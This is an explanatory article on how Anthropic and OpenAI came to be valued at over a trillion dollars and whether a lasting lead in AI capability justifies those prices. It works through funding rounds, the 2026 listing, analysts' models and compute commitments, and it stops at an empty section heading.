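# AI company valuations and the assumption of a lasting lead in intelligence

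## How leading AI companies came to be valued on a lasting lead

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train most of the strongest publicly available AI models. Investors have valued Anthropic and OpenAI, which do little else, very highly. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was raising private money that month at a reported valuation of $1.25 trillion. Google's AI work has no separate valuation because it is part of a company that also has a very large search business.

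Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a record of steady profit, so investors who buy at these prices are paying mainly for profits expected years from now. Those profits are easiest to predict if a company has a lasting lead, meaning a capability advantage that rivals cannot overcome for years. This idea predates the trillion-dollar prices. OpenAI designed its corporate structure around a similar idea in 2019, Anthropic presented a version of it to investors in 2023, and people in the industry have disputed it for nearly as long.

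### What a leading lab sells

A leading lab is a company that trains models at or near the frontier, the highest capability any publicly available model has reached at a given date. It sells access to those models. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Anthropic offers its Claude models through its own applications and a platform for software developers. Customers ask questions, submit documents, or delegate whole jobs that involve searching sources, editing files and running code.

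Some users pay a monthly subscription. A business that builds Claude into its own software pays by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. In September 2026, the list price for Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's strongest models, was $10 per million tokens sent in and $50 per million tokens generated, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) by AllMind, which builds its own product partly on Anthropic's models. Quartz reported in February 2026 that businesses accounted for roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue.

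These are closed models, which customers can reach only through the owner's service or a partner's. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without paying its developer for each use. Much of the argument about valuations is about how good open-weight models are and how quickly they improve.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI company includes the expensive chips that run its models. Mawson (2026), in *Anthropic races ahead of OpenAI to listing line*, cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's gross margin had risen from under 40% to more than 70%. The company still has to fund the development of its next model.

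### How a share price becomes a valuation

A private company's valuation comes from the sale of a small part of it. In a funding round, the company sells new shares to investors at an agreed price, and the valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. This valuation is called "post-money" because it includes the cash just raised. When Anthropic announced a $30 billion round in February 2026 at $380 billion post-money, the new investors were buying about 8% of the company. Their price set the value of the other 92% too, although those shares were not sold in the round. A sale of existing shares to outsiders also sets a price. Fortune (2025) named Thrive Capital, T. Rowe Price and SoftBank among the buyers in one such sale of OpenAI shares in October 2025.

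In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public and lists them on an exchange. It must first file a prospectus, Form S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026) and filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. US procedure requires the public filing at least 15 days before the road show, a round of meetings at which the company presents itself to large investors. The company and its banks use those investors' orders to judge how much they can charge for the shares.

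Anthropic first planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but ended up offering 980 million at $83, according to Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. At that price, a $1.5 trillion valuation implies roughly 18 billion shares in all, so the public bought a little over 5% of the company. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put the company's own proceeds at about $79.4 billion and reported that seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, had agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock at the same price. Google, one of Anthropic's shareholders, also competes with it and supplies it with computing power.

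Most of the money goes into computing. Ortutay reported that Anthropic had already signed leases and other deals committing it to spend about $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years.

To compare a valuation with the size of a business, investors usually start from run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In *Anthropic's Claude Drives Strong Revenue Growth While Powering 'Manus' Sensation*, Osawa, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo gave the common method, which is to multiply the past month's revenue by twelve. For a fast-growing company, the result is well above its revenue over the previous year. Dividing the valuation by yearly revenue gives the sales multiple. In May 2026 Anthropic stated a run-rate of $47 billion and raised money at a $965 billion valuation, a multiple of about 20.5.

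An investor also has to decide what a distant profit is worth now. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which future profits are marked down to today's value. At 10% a year, $100 of profit due in ten years is worth about $39 today. A buyer who pays a high multiple of current sales therefore needs the later profits to be very large even after this markdown. Those profits also have to survive competition, which normally pushes prices down toward costs.

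### Three claims in one phrase

People who speak of an AI company's lasting lead can mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another.

A lasting lead may mean that one company reaches the frontier and stays first. If this single-leader claim holds, customers who need the best model can buy it only from that company, which has wide freedom over what to charge.

A weaker version, the top-tier claim, is that a handful of labs take turns at the frontier and nobody else can join them. Whether it is true depends on the lag, the time between the frontier reaching a capability level and a given follower reaching it. The lag must stay long for outsiders, but it can be a few weeks among the members. An investor could be right about the group and still lose money if they pick the member that drops out or if the members undercut one another on price.

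The last possibility is profit without a lead. A company might earn high profits for years while rivals' models are just as good, because customers have built their work around its products, or because it has the sales force, contracts, chips or cheap capital that others lack. Profits of this kind are common among successful software companies.

Any of the three claims can be true without the others. For example, one lab could stay first while most customers choose something cheaper and nearly as good. The single-leader claim would then be true, but the shares would be a poor buy.

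### OpenAI's cap on profits, 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founders cared from the start about who would be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In an email of May 2015, Sam Altman, who became its chief executive, wrote that if someone was going to build it anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do so first. Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025) quote the email in *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter in which former OpenAI employees, law professors and others opposed the company's later restructuring.

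By 2019 the nonprofit needed more money than donors would give. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced a new subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investment but capped what each investor could earn. For the first round the cap was 100 times the stake, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. It also told investors that its mission came before their returns, and that it would be willing to merge with a like-minded organization even if this reduced their payouts to nothing.

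A ceiling that high would matter only if OpenAI created enough value to exceed it. OpenAI wrote that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. The post discussed how much value the company might create but made no explicit claim about rivals.

Altman went further in an interview with the newsletter StrictlyVC. He said that if OpenAI succeeded at AGI, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe." In physics, a light cone is everything a signal sent from here and now could ever reach, so the phrase means roughly all the value anyone could ever create. Hedley and colleagues date the remark to 2020, but the recording they cite is from May 18, 2019, two months after the cap.

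This is the most extreme form of the single-leader claim, in which one organization comes first and leaves nothing significant for anyone else. Altman hedged it with an "if" and a "maybe", and was not using it to sell shares. He added that such a prize was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have," which is the argument for capping investors' returns.

### Anthropic's pitch deck, 2023

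ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and drew a million users within days. Fortune (2023) reported in January that a $10 billion investment by Microsoft, together with other share purchases, had brought OpenAI's valuation to just under $29 billion. That spring Anthropic was trying to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, and the news site TechCrunch obtained the slides it was showing to investors.

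Anthropic planned to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and build a model with the working name Claude-next, according to the slides as reported in AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown*. It promised a system ten times more powerful than the best then available and estimated that it would cost a billion dollars to develop. It expected training to take about 10^25 arithmetic operations on tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic wrote that models of this kind "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" and, in a sentence often quoted since, that companies that train the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

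The subject of that sentence is plural, so Anthropic was describing a group of companies that pulls away from everyone else, which is the top-tier claim, and offering investors a chance to fund a place in it. The wording allows two readings of "anyone." Some readers think it includes OpenAI and Google, in which case whoever trained the best model of those years would stay ahead of even its closest peers, and the claim is about a single leader. Others think Anthropic meant only newcomers.

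It also doesn't specify the mechanism. "Subsequent cycles" suggests that each generation of models helps to produce the next, either by earning the money to build it or by doing part of the research. AIwire quotes a description of Claude-next as a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching." This fits the second reading, though the money would matter under both.

### "We have no moat"

At almost the same time, a Google engineer was arguing the reverse. In early April 2023, Luke Sernau circulated a memo inside the company titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI." A moat, a term made famous by the investor Warren Buffett, is whatever protects a business from its competitors (Fortune, 2023). After the memo leaked, Patel and Ahmad (2023) verified that it was genuine and published it for SemiAnalysis on May 4 as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that it was one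 employee's opinion and that they did not agree with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, said in an interview a couple of months later that he too disagreed with its conclusions.

Sernau's argument started from the leak of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released to researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, somebody made its parameters public, and hobbyists and university groups could start from a capable model instead of training their own. They improved it with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on that can be thousands of times smaller than a full update. Each add-on cost about $100 to make, and people could stack one on another. Sernau wrote that outsiders with $100 and a model of 13 billion parameters were doing things that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters.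 He expected many people making quick, cheap improvements to eventually overtake a few companies making slow, expensive ones.

Sernau cited Vicuna, a model that a group of universities had trained for $300, partly on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. This was an early instance of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also cited a test in which Berkeley researchers asked people to compare the researchers' model, Koala, with ChatGPT. More than half the time, people preferred Koala or had no preference. Sernau admitted that ChatGPT kept a slight edge in that test and that the method behind Vicuna's reported scores was suspect.

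He thought secrecy would not help, because researchers kept leaving for other companies and took what they knew with them. He also thought customers would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good.

Sernau wrote "open source" where most people would now say "open-weight". If he was right, both the single-leader claim and the top-tier claim were false. But Sernau, the most quoted skeptic of leads, still thought a company could profit without one. He pointed to Chrome and Android, which Google gives away to gain influence over the web and the phone market, and urged the company to do the same with AI by owning the platform on which everyone else builds.

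### OpenAI gives up the cap, 2025

Two years later, OpenAI abandoned part of the reasoning behind its 2019 structure. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) announced on May 5 that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated mission alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would stay in control, but the cap on returns would be removed. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but did not in a world of "many great AGI companies."

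He did not spell out the connection, but it seems to be that the rule for dividing a company's profits matters to the public if that company may end up with a large part of the world's wealth, whereas if many companies share the field, none will collect so much, and a cap mostly puts investors off. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because of the company's unusual structure, and Altman's letter said that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions.

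The chief executive who had once spoken of the light cone now rejected the single-leader claim in writing. His new wording is consistent with both the top-tier claim and companies profiting without a lead. It does not specify how many companies "many" means or whether latecomers could join them.

Removing the cap also raised the return a shareholder could hope for, as Parmy Olson pointed out in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished. She wrote that at OpenAI's valuation of $300 billion, some of its earliest backers might already be close to the cap, and that the best venture investments do exceed it. One firm's early $8 million in Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had grown 250-fold. Olson also recalled a version of the top-tier claim from Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank was putting $30 billion into OpenAI. Son expected four companies to make trillion-dollar profits from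 AI and wanted to run one of them.

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* valued the nonprofit's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which puts the whole company at about $500 billion. The nonprofit also received a right to significant additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion.

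### The prices, 2023 to 2026

Both valuations then climbed quickly. OpenAI closed a $122 billion round in the spring of 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic's valuation passed that figure two months later. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had lowered its target for the next round to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report of November 6 that the first $11 billion had arrived and that up to $9 billion more might follow. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the round was still open, according to *OpenAI's Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027.

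| Date | Company | Event | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | OpenAI | Microsoft investment and share purchases (reported) | just under $29 billion | Fortune |
| Spring 2023 | Anthropic | $300 million round (sought) | $4.1 billion | AIwire |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion round | $61.5 billion | AllMind |
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI | Round with SoftBank | $300 billion | Advisor Perspectives |
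| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion round | $183 billion | AllMind |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Change of structure | about $500 billion (implied) | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion round | $380 billion | AllMind |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion round | $852 billion | Mawson |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion round | $965 billion | AllMind |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $11 billion, round still open (reported) | $1.25 trillion | Deutscher |
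| November 2026 | Anthropic | Stock market listing at $83 a share | $1.5 trillion | Oreskovic |

Anthropic's valuation at listing was about 366 times the one it had sought three and a half years earlier. Investors from 2023 earned a smaller multiple because the company issued new shares in each later round, which reduced the percentage that earlier shareholders owned.

Investors and commentators continued to use all three claims. In the announcement of Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, which the Singaporean state investor GIC posted on its website, one backer said the company was in position "to lead the next phase of AI innovation," a single-leader claim, though only for one phase. Nigel Green, who runs the financial advisory firm deVere Group, described a broader bet. In remarks that Mawson quoted, he said buyers of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were counting on these companies to stay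 at the center of technological change "for years, perhaps decades." A company could do that as part of a top tier, or with no better models than anyone else. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead in June, largely because of its early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting" now that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion.

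Others treated fundraising itself as a source of advantage. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026), whichever company listed first would gain an immediate edge in securing chips, data centers and talent. After the listing, Pejic (2026) went further in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*. He argued that money converts so directly into model quality that access to capital is itself a moat, and that only Anthropic and Google now have enough capital. His argument is partly circular, since investors supply that capital because they expect a lead.

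*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the core plan in Anthropic's prospectus as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. The company told prospective shareholders that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Anthropic would have had no reason to write that if it expected its customers and contracts to protect it, so it was telling investors not to count on profit without a lead, at least in its own business.

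## What the prices require

Suppose an investor could buy all of Anthropic at its listing value of $1.5 trillion and wanted to earn 10% a year. After nine years, in late 2035, the company would have to be worth $1.5 trillion × 1.1^9, or about $3.5 trillion. By then it should be a mature business, and investors usually price those at a multiple of yearly profit. If they pay 25 times yearly profit, Anthropic would have to make about $141 billion a year.

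The revenue this takes depends on the net margin, the share of revenue left after all costs and taxes. A profit of $141 billion requires $566 billion of revenue at a net margin of 25%, and $1.4 trillion at 10%. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at about $16.9 billion. At that rate, revenue over a full year would be about $68 billion. It would then have to grow by about 27% a year for nine years to reach $566 billion, or by about 40% a year over the same period to reach $1.4 trillion.

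The same calculation for OpenAI, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, gives a profit of $118 billion, or $472 billion of revenue at a 25% margin. OpenAI told investors early in 2026 that it expected revenue of $280 billion by 2030, according to the PitchBook report *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026). If OpenAI meets that projection, its revenue would need to grow 11% a year for the next five years to reach $472 billion. But $280 billion is 14 times its annualized revenue when it made the projection.

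These calculations leave out new shares. If a company pays employees in shares or sells more of them to raise money, its total value has to grow faster than its share price. If Anthropic's share count rose by 2% a year, the company would have to be worth $4.2 trillion in 2035, and the profit required would be $169 billion. Shares promised before listing matter less, because the $1.5 trillion valuation seems to include them. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, reported that Anthropic was aiming for up to $1.4 trillion "fully diluted", a count that includes promised shares, when the top of its price range was $78 a share. The same count at $83 gives about $1.5 trillion. Dividends would lower the value required in 2035, since owners would receive part of their return before then.

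The multiple of 25 depends on how profit is assumed to grow after 2035. At a discount rate of 10%, an owner who collects all the profit should pay 25 times next year's profit only if profit will grow by 6% a year forever, because 1/(0.10 − 0.06) = 25. If buyers in 2035 pay only 15 times earnings, Anthropic needs a profit of $236 billion.

### Adding the length of the lead

Part of a leading lab's profit would survive the loss of its lead, and part would not. Call the part that depends on the lead π, and suppose the company collects it at the end of each year that the lead survives. Let p be the chance of keeping the lead through any one year, and r the discount rate. The chance that the lead lasts t years is p^t, and a payment t years away is worth 1/(1+r)^t of its face value today. Adding up all the years gives

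value of the lead = πp/(1+r) + πp²/(1+r)² + … = πp/(1+r−p).

The table uses a discount rate of 10%. Its last column gives the yearly π that would justify a $1.5 trillion valuation in the extreme case where the lead is the company's only source of value.

| Yearly chance of keeping the lead | Average years of extra profit | Value of the lead | π needed for $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | no limit | 10π | $150 billion |
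| 90% | 9 | 4.5π | $333 billion |
| 80% | 4 | 2.7π | $563 billion |
| 50% | 1 | 0.83π | $1.8 trillion |

A 10% yearly risk of losing the lead cuts its value by more than half, even though such a lead lasts nine years on average. Growth adds less value to a lead that may end than to a permanent one, because most of the growth comes after the lead is likely to have ended. If π grows by 5% a year, a permanent lead doubles in value to 20π, but a lead with a 90% chance of surviving each year rises only from 4.5π to 5.8π, and one with a 50% chance hardly changes.

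This matters for Anthropic because nearly all the profit in the opening example is years away. A lead with a 90% chance of surviving each year has a 39% chance of lasting until late 2035. Anyone buying the shares then would face the same yearly risk, so if the profits depended wholly on the lead, they would pay about five or six times earnings rather than 25. The $1.5 trillion price therefore makes sense only if the lead is close to permanent or if most of the profit does not depend on it.

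The formula also assumes that a company which loses the lead never regains it, but leading labs do take turns. A lab that is first half the time, forever, would collect an average of π/2 a year, which is worth 5π at a 10% discount rate. This is slightly more than the value of a lead that has a 90% chance of surviving each year but never returns once lost.

Three labs that each lead a third of the time are worth 3.3π each, or 10π together, the same as one permanent leader. The top-tier claim can therefore support very high prices if π stays the same size when several companies compete for it, but that is a strong assumption. Customers may not pay much extra for a lab that leads only half the time and is never more than a few weeks ahead of its closest rival. If competition halves π, that lab is worth 2.5π instead of 5π. Investors also have to divide the total among every lab in the group.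 The combined price of Anthropic and OpenAI is about $2.75 trillion, excluding Google's AI work.

### What professional valuations assume

In late May 2026, the leading labs were valued at 20 to 35 times their annual sales, with Anthropic at the low end and OpenAI near the top. In *Moat or Mirage?*, written for the investment adviser Research Affiliates, Brightman (2026) converted these figures into multiples of profit. If a third of revenue became after-tax profit, an assumption he called extremely generous, the labs would be valued at 61 to 106 times earnings. At a 10% margin, the range would be 200 to 350. Brightman declined to name a fair price because he considered the inputs too uncertain.

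In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (August 2026), Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, calculated how much revenue Anthropic would need to justify a rumored listing price of $2 trillion. He assumed an after-tax operating margin of 30% and a cost of capital (a discount rate that covers lenders as well as shareholders) of 10%. Anthropic would then need close to $1.2 trillion of yearly revenue if the AI market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. These figures imply that a mature Anthropic would be worth about 14 times its after-tax operating profit, a stricter assumption than 25 times earnings. Damodaran made the same calculation for all sellers of AI products and services together. At a combined value of $5 trillion and a 20% margin, they would need $5 trillion of yearly revenue in ten years.

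In October, after the prospectus appeared, Damodaran (2026) made his own forecast in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* and valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, almost exactly the value at which it listed three weeks later. According to *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, he assumed revenue of nearly $1 trillion by 2036, an operating margin of 27.5%, a cost of capital of 9.74%, and $1 of investment for every $3 of added revenue. His estimates for 2036 revenue ran from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best.

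In June, when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, Rolfes (2026) calculated in *Anthropic*, a PitchBook analysis, that the price required $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030, meaning cash left after operating costs, taxes and capital spending. That would take $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue. He used a 12% discount rate and assumed 3% annual growth once the business matured. His base case valued Anthropic at less than $965 billion. The $1.5 trillion at which it later listed is near the top of his bull case.

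Morningstar, which owns PitchBook and also sells research to investors, was more optimistic. *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion* (Khan, 2026) gives the whole estimate, rather than any particular part of the forecast, an uncertainty rating of "Very High", Morningstar's second-highest level.

 On the first day of trading, Khan (2026), in *Anthropic*, left the $1.7 trillion unchanged.

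| Valuation of Anthropic | Value | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Damodaran, October | $1.48 trillion | Revenue near $1 trillion by 2036, 27.5% operating margin |
| Rolfes, June, bear | $180–290 billion | 2030 revenue of $150–200 billion, free cash flow of $25–40 billion |
| Rolfes, June, base | $550–875 billion | 2030 revenue of $250–350 billion, free cash flow of $75–120 billion |
| Rolfes, June, bull | $1.15–1.65 trillion | 2030 revenue of $400–500 billion, free cash flow of $160–225 billion |
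| Khan, November, bear | $500 billion | Revenue growth of 22% a year for five years, 6 times 2027 sales |
| Khan, November, base | $1.7 trillion | Growth of 47% a year, 13 times 2027 sales |
| Khan, November, bull | $3 trillion | Growth above 60% a year, 26 times 2027 sales |

Dividing each of Khan's values by its multiple gives lower 2027 sales in the bull case ($115 billion) than in the base case (about $131 billion), so he may have defined the two multiples differently.

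### Which inputs need a lead

All these models assume a much larger market for AI, which can grow without any company having a lead. Khan points out that Fortune 500 companies spending more than $100,000 a year on Claude still devote less than 0.1% of their total spending to it. That leaves room for growth, but OpenAI and Google can compete for that spending too.

Anthropic's share of that market and its margin there depend on what keeps customers from going elsewhere. Khan (2026), in *Chasing New Frontiers*, gives Anthropic a "narrow" moat and expects it to earn unusually high returns for the next ten years. The main reason he gives is its research know-how, including its use of models to develop new models, and he expects the company to stay at the frontier. He gives less weight to switching costs, the trouble and expense of moving to another supplier. His base case therefore depends largely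 on the top-tier claim. In his bull case, Anthropic also takes significant market share from OpenAI, Google and the suppliers of open-weight models, which is closer to the single-leader claim.

His bear case mainly assumes that businesses adopt AI slowly and that models improve slowly, not that a rival overtakes Anthropic. The $500 billion figure is therefore not an estimate of what the company would be worth without its lead.

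Rolfes relies much more on switching costs. He puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to twelve months and argues that Anthropic's real protection is that customers have built Claude Code, its programming tool, into their software development and compliance systems. If the half-life describes the chance of keeping a lead, p is between 0.25 and 0.5, and the lead is worth between 0.29π and 0.83π, or less than one year's extra profit. Almost all the value in his model has to come from profit earned without a lead.

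In *Here's How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Building Economic Moats*, also for Morningstar, Kothari (2026) credits both companies with network effects and cost advantages. Either company can benefit from these without staying ahead of the other. Brightman likewise thinks the strongest argument for durable profits is that labs become part of their customers' daily work. But he counters that businesses are adopting software that sends each task to whichever model offers the best price and performance, which makes it easy to switch suppliers. Damodaran thinks nobody has fully tested whether Anthropic's customers will stay, especially in a recession.

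Analysts disagree so much about the inputs that their valuations vary widely. *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) reports that New Constructs, a research firm, thought Anthropic might be worth $144 billion and calculated that the company would need twice Nvidia's profits by 2035 to justify a $2 trillion price. Khan's bull case is about 20 times the $144 billion estimate.

Cape Fear Advisors showed how much a buyer's return on Anthropic depends on next year's revenue. It assumed a price of $2 trillion and later growth matching Alphabet's best ten years. Anthropic's short history is consistent with revenue next year of either $82 billion or $193 billion. At $82 billion, the buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% on US government bonds. At $193 billion, the buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year.

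Phalippou, who writes about valuation in private markets, thinks such models are close to worthless for a company this young. He joked that estimates of $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion probably differ because one analyst assumes perpetual growth of 3% and the other 3.5%. In Rolfes's model, that change would raise the value of the mature business by only about 6%. Revenue and margin forecasts affect the result far more, which supports Phalippou's broader complaint that nobody knows the inputs.

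### Fixed computing bills

Anthropic's results so far do little to settle the matter. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and its net loss was $80.7 billion. About $72 billion of the loss was a non-cash accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Damodaran put the operating loss without that charge at more than $8 billion. Mowshowitz called the company profitable because it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year. The two measures can differ widely because cash flow leaves out costs such as shares given to employees.

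Anthropic reported an operating profit for the second quarter, but its revenue growth slowed in the third. Damodaran attributes the slowdown to OpenAI gaining market share, Anthropic running short of computing capacity, and some businesses moving to cheaper open models.

Computing is Anthropic's largest cost. It came to $8.945 billion in the first half, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026), or about 55% of revenue. The company has also promised to buy far more, and published totals for those promises differ by hundreds of billions of dollars.

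Much of the confusion arose because the table of contractual obligations in the first public prospectus was blank, as Cape Fear Advisors noted, so readers had to add up the contracts themselves. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives its total in the title, while Mowshowitz got roughly $800 billion. Rolfes's total of at least $855 billion, reported in *Anthropic’s IPO to Cast Long Shadow Over Private AI Stocks* (Davis, 2026), included data center leases that had not started, minimum purchases, and agreements signed after June 30, the date of the half-year accounts.

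Anthropic then amended the filing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reported a new total of $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or rights to terminate, leaving about $682 billion of firmer commitments. Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) explained that a smaller figure, $276.2 billion, covers only the minimum that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity.

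A further amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) lists $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. The first twelve months' payments are slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Payments from then until the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year.

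Customers have made no comparable promise, and Davis noted that they can use Claude less without ending their contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, drew attention to this mismatch between Anthropic's commitments and its customers'. Suppose that in some future year Anthropic has revenue of $200 billion, a fixed computing bill of $117 billion and other costs of $40 billion, leaving a profit of $43 billion. If a rival's better model then takes 20% of its revenue, its profit falls to $3 billion, a drop of 93%. If the computing bill had fallen in proportion to revenue, the profit would have been about $26 billion.

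To include this risk in the formula for the value of a lead, suppose the company takes a one-time loss L on capacity it no longer needs when the lead ends. The value becomes (πp − (1−p)L)/(1+r−p). If L is two years of extra profit, or 2π, a lead with a 90% chance of surviving each year falls in value from 4.5π to 3.5π. A lead with a 50% chance falls from 0.83π to −0.83π, so the company would have been better off with neither the lead nor the contracts it signed to support it.

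Anthropic has some protection. It pays the three cloud companies only as they deliver the capacity, and Rolfes reported that either side can end its $1.25 billion-a-month contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. It could use spare chips for research or try to resell the capacity. It also had about $112 billion of cash at the end of June and raised another $79.4 billion by listing, enough by itself to cover roughly the first two years of commitments. Khan counts the long contracts as a strength because computing capacity is scarce. That holds as long as demand keeps growing, but a lab that falls behind may have to sell its spare capacity just when buyers want less of it.

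### A small chance of dominance

Other investors accept that the most likely outcome may not be worth $1.5 trillion, but think a small chance of an enormous one justifies the price. They compare the shares to a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right to buy something later at a fixed price. The holder can lose only what they paid for the option, while the possible gain is unlimited.

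*Frontier AI Labs*, a 2025 post from the newsletter East Wind, made this argument when OpenAI was valued at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion. It estimated that if AI replaced 20% of $8 trillion in service wages and the labs collected 20% of the savings, they would gain $320 billion in yearly revenue from ordinary business. AGI could bring in much more, and the post described the labs as a "call option" on that outcome. It expected the world's spending on direct access to models, one part of the ordinary business, to level off at tens of billions of dollars a year, which was too low. Anthropic alone now takes in about $68 billion a year, although some of that comes from subscriptions.

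Analysts have trouble with this part of the price. Rolfes wrote in March that the market "prices narrative and optionality" over business fundamentals. *Evaluating Expansion Assumptions in Modern Frontier AI Company Valuation*, by the investment bank Houlihan Lokey, describes the expansion assumptions behind these valuations as hard to quantify.

A simple test is to vary the probability that Anthropic comes to dominate. Suppose the company is worth $500 billion today if it never does (Khan's bear case), and either $10 trillion or $20 trillion today if it does.

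| Chance of dominance | Value if dominance is worth $10 trillion | Value if dominance is worth $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.6 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 5% | $1.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 10% | $1.5 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 20% | $2.4 trillion | $4.4 trillion |

If the prize is worth $10 trillion, a buyer at a $1.5 trillion valuation needs the company to have about a 10.5% chance of winning it to break even. At 5% the shares cost about 50% more than they are worth, and at 20% they are a bargain. Nobody can measure such a probability closely enough to tell these cases apart. The size of the prize is just as uncertain, and doubling the estimate roughly halves the probability needed.

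The argument is at least consistent across companies. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is fair if the company has about an 8% chance of dominating. Both prices can be fair if there is an 18% chance that one of the two companies dominates. That leaves an 82% chance that another company, such as Google, dominates or that none does.

But the prize has to be very large and last a long time. By the method of the opening example, a company worth $10 trillion today would need a profit of about $940 billion in 2035. At a 25% margin, that would take $3.8 trillion of revenue, three quarters of the revenue Damodaran calculated all AI companies together would need to justify a combined value of $5 trillion. If the dominant company had only a 50% chance each year of keeping its position, it would need extra profit of $12 trillion a year to be worth $10 trillion. The option argument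 therefore depends on the strongest form of the single-leader claim, that one company takes the lead and keeps it for many years.

The comparison with an option is also imperfect, because an option's buyer pays once and can then wait, while a lab has to keep paying for new models and computing capacity to stay competitive. If its revenue doesn't cover the cost, it has to borrow or sell more shares, which leaves existing owners with a smaller part of any eventual profits. Governments would also have to let the owners keep those profits. Brightman warns that governments can strengthen or weaken a lab's protection from competitors by decree, and a company that earned a large part of the world's income would give them a strong reason to intervene.

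## Economic theory on whether a lead lasts

The value of a lead depends mainly on the chance of keeping it from one year to the next. Economists have studied that chance for decades, mostly with patents in mind, and have reached different conclusions. In some models the leader of a race pulls steadily away, while in others challengers repeatedly replace the leader. The conclusions differ because of a few assumptions, some of which fit AI better than others.

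### What widens a gap

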